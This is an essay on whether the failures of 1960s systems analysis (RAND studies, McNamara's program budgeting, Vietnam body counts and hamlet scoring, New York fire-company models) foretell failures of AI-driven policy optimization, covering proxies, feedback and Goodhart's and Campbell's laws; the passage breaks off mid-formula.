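# Do the failures of 1960s systems analysis in social policy predict failures of AI-driven policy optimization?

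## What was systems analysis, and what would it mean for its failures to predict AI failures?

Systems analysis is a method for choosing among ways to reach a stated goal by estimating the costs and effects of each, usually with a quantitative model. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, developed it after the Second World War to help the United States Air Force choose weapons. In the 1960s and 1970s, American governments adopted it for civilian work such as budgeting social programs, placing fire companies and judging antipoverty programs. Several of those efforts have a reputation as failures, and some people now cite them as warnings about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little human direction. Whether the warning is sound depends on what the analysts were doing and on what it takes for one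 failure to predict another.

### From depth charges to bombers

*Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher 1968), a RAND guide for officials who used systems analyses, traces the method to wartime operations research. Weapons such as radar were so new that officers had no experience to plan from, so they turned to scientists.

American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes a typical problem. In 1941 British aircrews were damaging few German submarines. They set their depth charges to explode 100 feet down because a submarine had time, on average, to dive that far after spotting an aircraft. The physicist P.M.S. Blackett and his colleagues studied the combat records and saw that the average was misleading. A submarine at 100 feet was out of sight and would almost certainly escape. Pilots could still hit only the submarines they caught late, at about 25 feet. The crews changed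 the setting to 25 feet, and the results were so good that captured submariners thought the British had a new explosive.

Nobody disputed the goal in that case, and the next month's attacks would show whether the answer was right. Majone (1981) points out in *The Genesis of Applied Systems Analysis* that wartime operations repeated themselves, so analysts could check a theory built on earlier attacks against later ones.

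RAND began in 1946 as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became independent in 1948. Its researchers wanted a complete science of warfare, which meant studying weapons years from use and guessing how the enemy would behave. As Majone describes the change, operations researchers took a system as given and looked for its problems, while systems analysts, by then often economists, first worked out what the problem was and then which system to study.

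The first large attempt went badly. A team under the mathematician Edwin Paxson set out to find the best way to bomb the Soviet Union and ran calculations for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. According to Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, the team looked for the most damage per dollar in a single strike, and what came out was a huge fleet of cheap bombers of Second World War type. The team had ignored how little fissile material the country had for making bombs. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots who wanted a far more advanced aircraft, hated it. (Two RAND analysts, Fisher and Walker, in *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation*, remember the same project mainly for the computers and mathematics it stimulated. Both accounts can be true.)

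RAND's researchers called the underlying trouble the specification problem. It covered what a study was actually maximizing, what it ought to maximize, and whether anyone could be sure of finding an optimum in something as large and uncertain as a nuclear war. A second broad study, on air defense, also failed. RAND then gave up on a general theory of air war and took up narrower questions, such as where to base the bombers. According to Hounshell, these narrower studies established its reputation.

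### Why officials thought it would work on poverty

Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, hired RAND's chief economist, Charles Hitch, and made systems analysis part of the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS), which organized budgets by goals and programs. On August 25, 1965, President Lyndon Johnson told his Cabinet that the whole government would adopt the system, promising "the most modern management tools" and a finer life for every American at the least possible cost (Johnson, 1965, *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads*). *How Systems Analysis, Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, or Benefit-Cost Analysis First Became Influential* (Enthoven, 2019), a memoir by the former head of the Pentagon's systems analysis office, describes how the method spread from the Pentagon to other departments and, through RAND, to health, education and urban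 problems.

The expectation that systems analysis would work in social policy had some basis. Around 1950, experienced military analysts had said that techniques suited to choosing weapons would never carry over to strategy, because strategy was an art. In 1968 Quade and Boucher wrote that these skeptics had been "only partially right". Both men were at RAND and were judging RAND's work, but the Pentagon did rely on such studies by then, and a method that had spread from weapons to strategy might also spread to social policy. Its logic also seemed universal. Anyone who buys a car weighs what it does against what it costs, and a health department has goals, alternatives and a budget just as an air force does. California already had aerospace companies working on its public problems: Space-General on criminal justice and delinquency, Aerojet-General on waste, and North American Aviation on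 transportation.

Hounshell finds that RAND decided in 1966 to branch out into social policy because its work for McNamara's office had soured relations with the Air Force, its main customer. RAND's own account, *Our History*, says that Cold War worry about poverty and injustice abroad led researchers to notice the same things at home. Neither motive is evidence that systems analysis suited social problems.

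Some systems analysts had doubts early on. In *The Systems Approach and Public Policy* (1969), Quade wrote that the approach had succeeded in fields with limited problems and goals, centralized authority and an underlying design that analysts could model, and that analysts in government would have to adapt it to decentralized authority and politics. In *Analysis for Public Policy Decisions* (1972), he still thought it could help a great deal if analysts practiced it differently from the aerospace industry and the Pentagon. Fisher and Walker criticize the early studies more bluntly, saying that they often took little or no account of political, psychological and organizational effects, or of who gained and who lost.

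### The steps of an analysis

Quade and Boucher explain systems analysis with the example of Mr. Mits, who has decided to buy his wife a washing machine. The example is small enough to show every step, and it also shows where an AI agent could do the work.

| Step | Mr. Mits | What an AI agent could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Clean clothes with less labor | Turning a vague wish into a precise goal, which somebody still has to accept |
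| Proxy | Load capacity, as the feature that matters most | Proposing measures and gathering the data |
| Model | An estimate of what each machine will cost over five years, with water, power and repairs | Building the model and running it |
| Comparison | Capacity against five-year cost | Scoring far more alternatives than a person could, and devising new ones |
| Choice | He buys one | Placing the order, if he has authorized it |
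| Review | A year later, is laundry day any easier? | Tracking the results and correcting the model |

In real studies, analysts usually repeat the steps, questioning the data and reconsidering the goal, until they are satisfied or run out of money.

Mr. Mits's next problem is harder. He decides to spend more on raising his family's standard of living, and must choose between a new car, a piano and a trip to Europe. Quade and Boucher reserve the term "systems analysis" for this kind of choice, and would call the choice of a washing machine only cost-effectiveness analysis. The prices are easy to work out, but deciding what the family wants is hard, so they advise him to call in his wife. Most social policy is closer to this problem than to choosing a washing machine. An AI agent could price all three options at once, and might even predict how much each member of the family would enjoy them.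 But if he wants the car and she wants Europe, the answer depends on whose wishes count, which no estimate of costs or effects can settle.

How much of the final decision the agent takes over makes a large practical difference. In advisory use, a person decides after seeing the analysis, while in delegated use, the system's output takes effect unless someone stops it. Writers of the 1960s had advisory use in mind. Bradley (1968), in *Program Budgeting*, wrote that program budgeting was meant to aid the decision-maker, not replace him, and DonVito (1969), in *The Essentials of a Planning-Programming-Budgeting System*, took the same position. Quade and Boucher were less sure that use would stay advisory. They warned that a weak or busy administrator may ease his job by passing part of his responsibility to the analyst or the model. A formally advisory arrangement can therefore be close to delegated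 in practice.

### Proxies, feedback and strategic response

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the outcome they care about. Analysts usually have to use one. DonVito advises falling back on measures of performance or capacity when nobody can measure a program's ultimate benefit; for a preschool program, the measure might be the number of children who receive the service, which doesn't depend on whether they learn anything.

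Policy optimization means choosing, from the available policies *x*, the one with the highest score P(*x*) on a stated measure, subject to limits such as keeping the cost C(*x*) within a budget B. The outcome that people value, V(*x*), is not part of this calculation, so the procedure works only to the extent that a high P goes with a high V among the available policies. Quade and Boucher give an example where it would fail. If designs for a tactical aircraft are judged by the weight of bombs each can deliver, the winner will resemble a B-52, a giant long-range bomber.

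An analysis can have this fault even when it appears to succeed. Wartime analysts showed that large convoys of merchant ships were safer than small ones, and American Heritage counts the finding among their achievements. Majone reports that Hitch later objected to the measure they had used, the ratio of enemy losses to friendly losses. Large convoys scored well on it, but they also congested the ports and kept ships longer on each round trip, so a better ratio did not necessarily help win the war.

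Feedback here means a policy's effect on conditions held fixed in the model. If the Mits family washes twice as often because the new machine is so large, the five-year estimate of the water bill is wrong. Quade and Boucher give the example of a campaign against guerrillas in which killing bystanders may recruit more guerrillas. An analyst who holds the number of enemies constant will therefore overrate the harshest tactics.

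A strategic response is a change in behavior that people or organizations make to score well on a measure or avoid its consequences. Hitch described one in a 1964 speech, given while he was still at the Pentagon, that Quade and Boucher reprint at length. Yacht clubs use a formula to handicap boats of different shapes so they can race on equal terms. Serious competitors study the formula and commission odd boats that nobody would otherwise want, to earn a favorable handicap. The committee closes the loophole, and the designers look for another. Hitch worried that a weapons contract with a payment formula would work the same way, and that the Pentagon would get the system that best met its definition of a good one, which might be a rather poor weapon.

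Two later sayings summarize this. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to lose its link to the outcome once people use it as a target. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they distort both the indicator and the activity it measures.

### When an old failure predicts a new one

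An old failure predicts an AI failure if three conditions hold:

1. The alleged cause did produce the old failure.
2. The same cause is present when people use AI.
3. More capable analysis would not remove it.

Here, a failure that meets the conditions "predicts" others only in the sense that it gives a reason to expect the same kind of failure wherever the same cause is present. A handful of historical cases cannot support a stronger claim.

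Arguing from resemblance can support either a forecast of failure or one of success. An AI agent that searches for the best-scoring policy resembles Paxson's team with its 400,000 combinations, but it resembles Blackett's group with its depth charges just as much. In both cases, clever outsiders used numbers to tell officers how to do more damage. Paxson's work ended in a debacle, while Blackett's led to sunk submarines. Arguing from difference is no more reliable, as the military analysts of 1950 found.

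The bomber study shows how the conditions distinguish between causes. The team ignored the shortage of fissile material, but a more capable analyst, human or machine, would probably have included that constraint, so this cause fails the third condition. The project also needed more computing power than anyone had at the time, as Fisher and Walker note. That limit is gone, so this cause fails the second condition. The pilots, who were hostile to the study, wanted something other than damage per dollar. An agency that gives an AI system a single measure for a goal its own staff dispute will meet the same conflict, however good the system's calculations are. But the pilots' hostility may not meet the first condition, because it is unclear whether they sank the study or its mistakes would have sunk it anyway. Hounshell stresses the flawed assumptions.

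The third condition is probably the most important, because AI would mainly bring greater capability. Novick (1971), in *Program Analysis Revisited*, called recruiting and training analysts the largest single problem in applying program analysis. If the failures of the 1960s came from a shortage of analysts, they are a poor guide to a world in which analysis is plentiful. But Quade and Boucher list limits that they thought no amount of time or money would lift, including that measures of effectiveness are always approximate and that nobody has a satisfactory way to predict the future. Better machines may well improve forecasting, but they are less likely to produce a perfect measure of a goal on which people have not agreed. Strategic response is an intermediate case, because a better analyst can foresee more of the loopholes, but the people looking for them can also use AI.

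The test can give reasons to expect AI to fail, but not to expect it to succeed. If an old failure does not meet the conditions, it gives no reason to expect AI to fail in that way, but an AI agent could still go wrong for reasons that nobody had encountered in 1965.

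## What went wrong with McNamara's program budgeting and war measures?

Before 1961 each American military service wrote its own long-range plans and its own annual budget, and the two were largely unconnected. The plans looked years ahead and listed what the officers wanted, while the budget covered one year and sorted money by what it bought, such as personnel, procurement and construction. Nobody had to compare a Navy submarine carrying nuclear missiles with an Air Force bomber, although both were meant to destroy the same targets. The services also prepared for different wars. The Army stocked up for a long one and counted on the Air Force to fly its troops there, but the Air Force expected a short one and bought few transport planes.

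McNamara's answer was the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System (PPBS), in which he and Hitch combined program budgeting with systems analysis and a multiyear plan. American Affairs' *Accounting for State Capacity* traces program budgeting to the postwar commissions on government reorganization led by former President Herbert Hoover, and the law had required it at the Pentagon since 1949. Under those earlier reforms, the Coast Guard began to show what it spent on "Airlift rescues" instead of only salaries and travel.

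The civilian version had four main parts. A program structure regrouped an agency's spending by purpose; in the Pentagon's, submarine missiles, land-based missiles and long-range bombers all came under one heading, whichever service ran them. For each major program, a program memorandum stated what the agency recommended, which alternatives it had rejected and why. A multi-year program and financial plan projected the outputs and costs of the decisions, usually over five years. Special studies examined single questions in depth to supply evidence for the memoranda. Havens (1977) had spent ten years at the Budget Bureau, the White House office that ran the system, and at its successor. His *Looking Back at PPBS* explains that officials were meant to make the real decisions in the five-year plan, then translate its first year into the ordinary accounts that went to Congress.

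Weapons suited this kind of analysis. Two missiles with the same job can be compared by the number of targets each would destroy for a given sum, and engineers can estimate range, accuracy and cost before anyone builds them. RAND had also been collecting the data for more than a decade, and the Secretary of Defense could act on the results himself. Schlesinger (1967) points out in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* that the services fought out their budget disputes inside a single department, where outsiders, even Congress, had little influence on how the money was divided. Schlesinger was then an economist at RAND and later became Secretary of Defense, so his doubts about using the Pentagon as a model for everyone else did not come from hostility to the method.

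### Nine months to a new budget

Johnson's order of August 25, 1965 gave the civilian agencies a much larger task than choosing missiles. He set his Cabinet five aims: to identify the nation's goals "with precision," choose the most urgent among them, find the cheapest effective means of reaching them, project costs beyond the next year, and measure performance. He also told the Cabinet that no system could make decisions for them, though some people remember PPBS as a plan for government by computer.

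The timetable was very short. In a memorandum of the same day, the White House (1965) told agency heads to begin planning at once. In October, the Budget Bureau sent instructions to 22 agencies and encouraged 17 more to follow them. By May 1966, according to *PPBS comes to Washington* (Held, 1966), all the departments and most of the agencies were using the system in their rough spending plans for a fiscal year starting fourteen months later. They had about nine months to create planning staffs, work out what their programs were for and produce the first studies.

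Most government programs outside defense lacked the data that program budgeting needed. Schlesinger thought that McNamara's success owed a good deal to others' earlier work on defense statistics, and that for most other functions the government faced "an uphill fight". He cites the Senate's hearings on the cities, where John Lindsay, the mayor of New York, could not say how much federal aid his city received. Nobody else could establish whether it was closer to half a billion dollars or a billion. An analyst would have had to find out the amount of aid before studying what it accomplished.

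Time and trained staff would fix some of that trouble, but Schlesinger expected much of it to last because agencies have reasons to keep what they know to themselves. He expected a new agency hoping for a bigger budget to cooperate, but an old and independent one to hide some information and release much of the rest "in warped form". He didn't think honest or cleverer analysts would cure the problem, since the most damaging bias came from people who sincerely believed they were right. He also observed that the agencies with the most questionable premises were often the ones most skilled with the new quantitative tools. AI may soon let every agency produce an impressive analysis with little effort. If it does, the officials who review these analyses will see more that are skillfully done but rest on questionable premises.

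### What Congress's volumes reported in 1969

In 1969 the Joint Economic Committee of Congress published *The Analysis and Evaluation of Public Expenditures*, three volumes of papers by people who had run PPBS, studied it or attacked it. The broadest evidence comes from Keith Marvin and Andrew Rouse, who drew on more than 400 interviews in 16 agencies. They found five patterns of use, so civilian PPBS can't be judged as a single system. In general, the agencies went on planning and budgeting much as they had before. Even the White House's follow-up seems to have lapsed. Johnson had told agency heads in *Memorandum on the Operation of the Government-Wide Planning, Programing, and Budgeting Systems* that the budget director would report to him on their progress every quarter from early 1967, but Marvin and Rouse knew of no such report.

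In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that program budgeting could not have worked, for two reasons. First, defense was a bad model for civilian departments. The Pentagon had a small group of talented people who had spent years on its problems at RAND, and a secretary who understood their work and meant to use it. Few civilian departments had either. Second, and more fundamentally, nobody knew how to do program budgeting. People could describe it in general terms, but an order to adopt it was in effect an order to find better policies, and there is no formula for that. Agencies that could not find better policies could still fill in the forms, so they sent the Budget Bureau a great deal of paperwork. Wildavsky was defending policy analysis, which he thought would do better without the forms and deadlines.

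Other contributors to the same volumes were more favorable. Alice Rivlin, who had directed planning at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, thought it was good sense to ask what programs were for and what they achieved, and that the department had made a useful start. Robert Levine gave an encouraging account of the Office of Economic Opportunity, the new antipoverty agency, where planners had worked closely with the director almost from the beginning. Enthoven and his Pentagon colleague K. Wayne Smith reduced the system to a few ideas, including that decisions should rest on explicit criteria of the national interest, that officials should consider needs and costs together, and that they should always have real alternatives to choose from. All four were judging their own work. But their accounts fit Wildavsky's better than they first seem to, because the analysts did well where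 a person in charge wanted analysis, and Levine's agency was young enough to have few old habits to defend.

People who say that PPBS failed may mean that officials ignored good analysis, that nobody could do the analysis, or that analysts relied on a misleading measure. These failures have different remedies, and all three appear in the civilian record.

Congress is the clearest case of an audience that could not use the analysis. GAO's *Performance Budgeting*, a 1997 review of federal budget reforms by Congress's auditing agency, describes how agencies withheld the alternatives they had considered, often after Congress had asked for them. The Budget Bureau held that material used in preparing the budget was internal to the executive branch. Agencies had also built program structures that did not match the accounts in which Congress voted money, and the tables for translating one into the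 other proved too cumbersome. The Roosevelt administration had done far better with punch cards. Every ten days in the 1930s, according to American Affairs, the Treasury gave congressional leaders a report of about 200 pages on what public works were costing, and in return Congress let the administration choose its own projects.

Schlesinger argued that politicians also had a reason to avoid analysis. They benefit from announcing a program while it is cheap and letting the full cost appear later, but PPBS required them to add up the full cost first. Congress had passed a law in 1956 requiring five-year cost estimates for new programs, and everyone ignored it. Schlesinger tells of a farmer who turns down a technique that would raise his output by a tenth, because he already farms only half as well as he knows how. Similarly, he thought officials in many areas of government knew which activities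 were obsolete but lacked the political support to close them. In his view, more knowledge would not have helped them much, although he did expect numbers to make some arguments less ideological and so gradually change how agencies saw their problems.

When nobody could do the analysis, it was usually because nobody knew what a program accomplished. GAO gives the example of Upward Bound, which was meant to improve the skills and motivation of high school students from poor families. Officials could count students and dollars and see that some participants went on to do well, but they couldn't tell whether those students would have done well anyway. Rivlin came to a similar conclusion about social programs in general in *Systematic Thinking for Social Action* (1971). She wrote that analysts had learned a good deal about who was poor or sick and who would gain from a program, but little about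 how to produce better health or education services. A more capable analyst, human or machine, could have learned more from the Upward Bound records but would still have lacked a comparison group, because no one had set one up.

### The price of a death averted

Some civilian analysis did get done, and the best-known example came from Rivlin's department. Robert Grosse, who worked on it there, described it for the congressional volumes in a paper called *Problems of Resource Allocation in Health*. The department's analysts took a set of programs against disease and injury, estimated what each would cost from 1968 to 1972 and how many deaths it would prevent, and divided the cost by the deaths. They also worked out a benefit-cost ratio for each program, in which the benefits were the medical bills it would save and the earnings that people would otherwise have lost to illness or early death.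 In rounded figures, part of the result looked like this:

| Program | Cost per death averted | Benefits per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belt use | $90 | $1,350 |
| Cervical cancer | $3,500 | $9 |
| Lung cancer | $6,400 | $6 |
| Breast cancer | $7,700 | $4.50 |
| Syphilis | $22,300 | $17 |
| Tuberculosis | $22,800 | $4.40 |
| Cancer of the colon and rectum | $42,900 | $0.50 |
| Arthritis | No deaths averted | $42 |

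The cervical cancer program would cost about $119 million and prevent some 34,200 deaths, or roughly $3,500 per death prevented. The colon and rectum cancer program would cost $7.3 million and prevent about 170 deaths. At those average rates, a million dollars would prevent about 288 deaths in the first program and 23 in the second. The difference is so large that the estimates could be off by a factor of five without changing which program ranks first. A department that had never compared the two figures could easily have spent the million on the less effective program, which is the strongest argument for having done the analysis.

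Other parts of the ranking were much less secure. Syphilis control ranks well below cervical cancer control on cost per death averted, but well above it on the benefit-cost ratio, which counts money and earnings saved. Arthritis kills almost no one, so it has no place in a ranking by cost per death averted. But it cripples people for decades, and the arthritis program has a higher benefit-cost ratio than any cancer program in the table. Both measures are reasonable, and choosing between them requires a judgment about whether a department of health exists to prevent deaths, relieve suffering or keep people at work. The analysts could show the Secretary that the choice mattered, but they could not determine from their data which measure he should use.

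Both measures also omitted things that most people care about. The count of deaths averted treated a death at 25 the same as a death at 80. The benefit-cost ratio weighted deaths by earnings, so people who were retired or badly paid counted for less. Neither measure included pain, except through the bills and lost wages that came with it. Neither showed who would receive the help, which mattered to a government that was also trying to reduce poverty.

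The table also reports average costs, while an official with extra money to spend needs marginal costs. If *C* is a program's cost and *D* the deaths it averts, the table gives *C*/*D*, but the official needs the cost per additional death averted, Δ*C*/Δ*D*. The two differ because a screening program usually begins with the women who are easiest to reach or most likely to be ill, so each further million dollars finds fewer cases. A program with a low average cost per death averted can therefore be a poor use of additional money. Grosse understood this and discussed how returns fell as programs grew, but the ranking alone doesn't show it.

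The seat belt program, at the top of the table, rested on the weakest evidence. Its cost per death prevented was so low because the program was mainly persuasion, which costs little, and because the analysts assumed that persuasion would work. They estimated that about $2 million would prevent nearly 23,000 deaths. Belts do save people who wear them, but a campaign may not get people to wear them. In 1974 Leon Robertson and colleagues published a test of this in a town whose cable television ran on two separate lines. They showed belt advertisements to the households on one line for nine months and had observers record which drivers wore belts. The advertisements made no difference. That was one campaign in one place, so it doesn't prove that the department's would have failed.

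The top option in any ranking of estimates is often good, but it is also the most likely to be overrated. An AI agent comparing ten thousand programs instead of a dozen would have far more chances to choose one because of an error in its favor, unless it discounted its less reliable estimates.

### How the civilian system ended

The civilian system ended in June 1971, when the Office of Management and Budget, which had replaced the Budget Bureau the year before, told agencies that they no longer had to submit multi-year plans, program memoranda or special studies with their budgets. The notice did not mention PPBS by name. Allen Schick, a political scientist who specialized in budgeting, examined the causes in *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973). He found that Johnson's officials had imposed the system everywhere at once with little preparation, offended the people who already ran the budget,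 and tried to do the work without enough resources, good analysts or data. Schick thought the most important cause was that PPBS never became part of the routines by which agencies put together and defended their budgets, so they could drop it without disrupting anything.

Havens saw the same separation from inside. The new analysts shut out the budget staff, with "a not-too-subtle hint" that they should stick to counting beans, and so lost the people who knew how money moved through the government. But he thought part of PPBS had survived. Budget staff had found explicit comparisons of costs and benefits useful, and they began to require them as part of the ordinary process. In his view, PPBS became effective just when people stopped treating it as special. He also saw its influence in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, which required five-year projections.

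Havens had a career in this work to defend, and his claim is hard to check because a practice with no name leaves few traces, but it agrees with Schick's diagnosis. GAO is harsher, arguing that PPBS rested on an implicit assumption that systematic analysis could substitute for political judgment. Havens answers that almost nobody involved believed this, and that the idea of Lyndon Johnson handing his political choices to technicians is absurd. Johnson's own words to the Cabinet support Havens about the intention. The paperwork also gives GAO's reading some support. Agencies were instructed to define their goals precisely, but Congress had often passed a program only by leaving its goals vague, so following the instructions required analysts to settle political questions.

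The Pentagon kept its version after 1971 and added "execution" to the name in 2003. In March 2024 a commission created by Congress to examine the system recommended replacing it with a new Defense Resourcing System, largely because the old cycle was too slow to move money toward new technology. In January 2025 the department published a plan for carrying out parts of the reform. More than sixty years of use is evidence that program budgeting is workable, but weaker evidence that it produced good decisions, since a large organization can keep a procedure for decades because people's jobs have come to depend on it.

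### Counting bodies

McNamara's reputation for misplaced faith in numbers comes more from the Vietnam War than from any budget. In the Second World War, a general could measure progress by how far the front had moved, but Vietnam had no front. The American command's strategy was attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, could replace them. The number of enemy dead was the obvious measure of progress, and it also became a measure of individual officers' performance.

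Officers responded as Campbell's law would predict. Units had an incentive to count dead civilians as guerrillas, count the same body twice, or guess high. In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the Ninth Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy killed but captured only 748 weapons. The Army's inspector general later estimated that between 5,000 and 7,000 of the casualties had been civilians. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed the Army generals who had held command in Vietnam, 61 percent of those who answered said that body counts were often inflated. This admission did not help the generals' reputations, so self-interest is unlikely to explain it.

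Even an accurate body count would have been a poor proxy for the enemy's ability and will to continue, so inflated counts may not have been the main problem. In 1995 the Vietnamese government put its side's military dead from 1954 to 1975 at 1.1 million, somewhat more than the Pentagon had claimed during the war. Both totals are rough, they cover different periods, and the Vietnamese figure may include soldiers who died of disease, so they can't confirm the count from any single battle. But North Vietnam did lose enormous numbers of soldiers and kept fighting, which makes it hard to argue that the strategy failed only because the enemy's reported losses weren't real.

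Enthoven's office at the Pentagon had noticed part of the reason during the war. Its analysts studied reports of individual fights and found that the enemy had started most of them and could usually break off when it chose. North Vietnam could therefore fight less whenever it needed to keep its losses to a rate it could replace, and sending more American troops would not change that. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and Smith complained that systems analysis had too little influence on the war, since the commanders in Vietnam set the strategy and the office could only comment from Washington. They were defending themselves, but their analysis was right on this question, and the people with authority did not act on it. Commanders relied on the misleading body count, contrary to the usual story that McNamara's analysts lost the war by counting bodies.

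### Scoring hamlets

The war's other famous measure, the Hamlet Evaluation System, was more ambitious. From 1967, American advisers graded most of South Vietnam's hamlets, more than 12,000, every month from A (most secure) to E, with a separate category for those under Viet Cong control. Late that year, officials used the system to report that about two-thirds of the population lived in relatively secure places. At the end of January 1968, communist forces launched the Tet Offensive, attacking cities and towns across the country.

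One weakness of the early version was that an adviser graded his own district, and a poor grade reflected on him. The designers replaced it with a questionnaire. Advisers now answered specific questions, 169 in all, on matters such as whether armed guerrillas had entered the hamlet or whether its officials slept there at night, and a computer turned the answers into grades. It did so by Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For a given aspect of security, the calculation was roughly

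P(grade | answers) ∝ P(grade) × P(answer 1 | grade) × P(answer 2 | grade) × …

The computer began with a probability for each grade, then raised the probability of grades in which the reported answers would be common and lowered it for grades in which they would be rare. It combined the scores for different aspects into an overall grade, rounding to whole letters as it went. The advisers did not know the weights, which made it hard for them to aim for a particular result. This was better protection against strategic answers than the system had before, and better than many performance measures have today.

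The grades also guided bombing, and hamlets with worse grades were bombed more. The officers choosing targets saw only the letter grade, which was based on a rounded score, so two hamlets with almost identical answers could be rated a whole grade apart. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin used this rounding as something close to an experiment. They recovered the original formula, recalculated the unrounded scores, and compared hamlets just above the rounding cutoffs with hamlets just below. The two groups had looked alike beforehand, but the rounding caused those just below to be bombed more.

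The bombing backfired. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a hamlet had a local Viet Cong squad by about 27 percentage points, in a sample where 38 percent of hamlets had one. It also increased Viet Cong political activity, weakened local government and reduced participation in noncommunist civic life. Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between the Marines' and the Army's areas of operation. The Marines put more effort into living among villagers and providing services, while the Army relied on overwhelming firepower. Insurgents attacked more on the Army's side, and people there thought worse of the Americans and of their own government. This second result is less certain because the two forces differed in other ways.

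The evidence from the cutoffs is unusually good for a historical question. It applies only to hamlets near a cutoff, and bombing might have affected places the Viet Cong already controlled completely in a different way. But those middling hamlets were the ones whose loyalty was still in doubt, so a government trying to win people over would most want to know how bombing affected them.

The mistake was to assume that bombing an insecure hamlet would make it safer. Despite the rounding, the grades may have been a fair guide to which hamlets were insecure. But a low grade led to bombing, the bombing made the hamlet less secure, and the next low grade seemed to justify more bombing, a feedback loop like the one in Quade and Boucher's guerrilla example. Better questions and a more accurate computer would only have directed the bombs to insecure hamlets more reliably.

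Wartime analysts could have found this out. They had the formula, the monthly grades and the records of air strikes. Donald Campbell and Donald Thistlethwaite had already published the method of comparing cases on either side of a cutoff in a 1960 study of scholarships for high school students.

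## How did the New York fire models help decide which fire companies to close?

Like McNamara's Pentagon, and unlike most civilian agencies, the New York City Fire Department had years of data and a leader who wanted analysts' advice. It had recorded five years of alarms on punch cards, which nobody had analyzed, and its chief, John O'Hagan, saw the RAND researchers as allies.

Mayor Lindsay's budget director, Frederick Hayes, first asked the Ford Foundation to pay for a RAND-like institute devoted to the city's problems. When that fell through, he invited RAND to the city, which led to the New York City-RAND Institute. Its fire project ran from January 1968 to September 1975. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) gives the project's history and counts it as a success. Peter Kolesar, who co-wrote the paper, had belonged to the project team.

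Between 1963 and 1968, alarms rose from 116,000 to 227,000 a year, while the number of firefighters hardly changed. Some fire companies answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour. (A company is a crew with its vehicle. Engine companies pump water, and ladder companies force their way in, rescue people and let out the hot gases.) O'Hagan needed relief for exhausted crews, but the department's costs were rising by more than 20 percent a year, mostly because of wages, and City Hall needed to save money.

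The institute had few supporters outside City Hall and the chief's office. Lindsay had hired RAND without consulting the agencies it would study, and some of their staff thought the researchers were spying for the mayor. The city's comptroller, Abraham Beame, thought professors at the City University could do the same work for less. A parallel project with the police achieved little in its early years, and the researchers never won over the senior commanders there.

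The fire team's first assignment was the overloaded communications system, which still used telegraph bells. The researchers soon persuaded the department that the bigger question was how many companies it needed, where to station them and how many to send to each alarm. They slept in firehouses, rode to fires and spent months cleaning up the punch cards.

### From distance to time

After days of calculating the effects of one proposal after another, Kolesar asked why there was no general law for how many fire companies a city needed and where they should go. Edward Blum, who led the project, replied that the distance to a fire is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of companies, because distance scales with the square root of area.

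If *n* companies are spread over an area *A*, each covers a patch of size *A*/*n*. The patch is about √(*A*/*n*) across, and the average trip is some fraction *k* of that:

D = k√(A/n)

A city that wants to halve the average distance therefore needs four times as many companies. Kolesar and Blum (1973) developed the law in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances* and proposed using it to divide companies among districts and to predict how a plan would affect response times.

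A company that is already at a fire cannot answer another alarm, so the researchers subtracted the average number of busy companies, *b*:

D = k√(A/(n − b))

Kolesar and Blum had derived the law for an endless city with alarms spread evenly across it, and the Bronx met neither condition. Testing the law on real neighborhoods would have meant removing fire companies to see what happened. Ignall, Kolesar and Walker (1978) call this "an unthinkable procedure" in *Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models*, so they used a computer simulation of the Bronx instead. Across seven runs of about 3,500 alarms each, they varied the number of ladder companies from 12 to 31 and the alarm rate from 5 to 30 an hour, holding the rate constant within each run. In a typical run, the distance fell with the 0.501 power of the number of companies available, almost exactly a square root. For averages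 over whole runs, the best-fitting power was about 0.62, which they judged close enough.

The next step was to turn distance into time. Nobody in the department knew how fast its vehicles traveled, so the team equipped crews with stopwatches. Some of the watches hit firehouse walls or fell mysteriously off trucks, because the union suspected an efficiency drive, but enough survived. Kolesar, Walker and Hausner (1975), in *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*, used the results to test a simple physical model. On a short run, a fire engine speeds up for half the distance and slows down for the other half, so the time grows with the square root of the distance. On a longer run it reaches a cruising speed, and each further mile adds the same amount of time. With *a* for the acceleration and *v* for the cruising speed, the model is

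T = 2√(D/a) for short runs

T = v/a + D/v for long runs

and the changeover comes at the distance *v*²/*a*. Swersey, Goldring and Geyer (1993), in *Improving Fire Department Productivity*, give a version with numbers from experiments in four smaller cities, where the changeover came at 0.38 miles. A quarter-mile run took about 1.05 minutes, a one-mile run 2.35 and a two-mile run 4.05.

The New York experiment also suggested that traffic and the time of day made little difference, which surprised the department. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, the chief's daughter, wrote *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood* to rebut a book that blames him for much of the destruction in the city's poor neighborhoods, but she quotes the RAND reports at length. According to the reports, average speed fell by about 20 percent in the worst hour of the morning. The team had enlisted companies with moderate workloads, because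 the busiest had no time to keep records. It had also counted only trips that began at the firehouse, while on a bad night in the Bronx crews went straight from one fire to the next. The stopwatch data were therefore least representative of the most overworked companies.

### The regional formula

Kolesar (1975), in *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times*, combined the two relationships in one formula for a whole district:

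ET = α + β[A/(n − λES)]^γ

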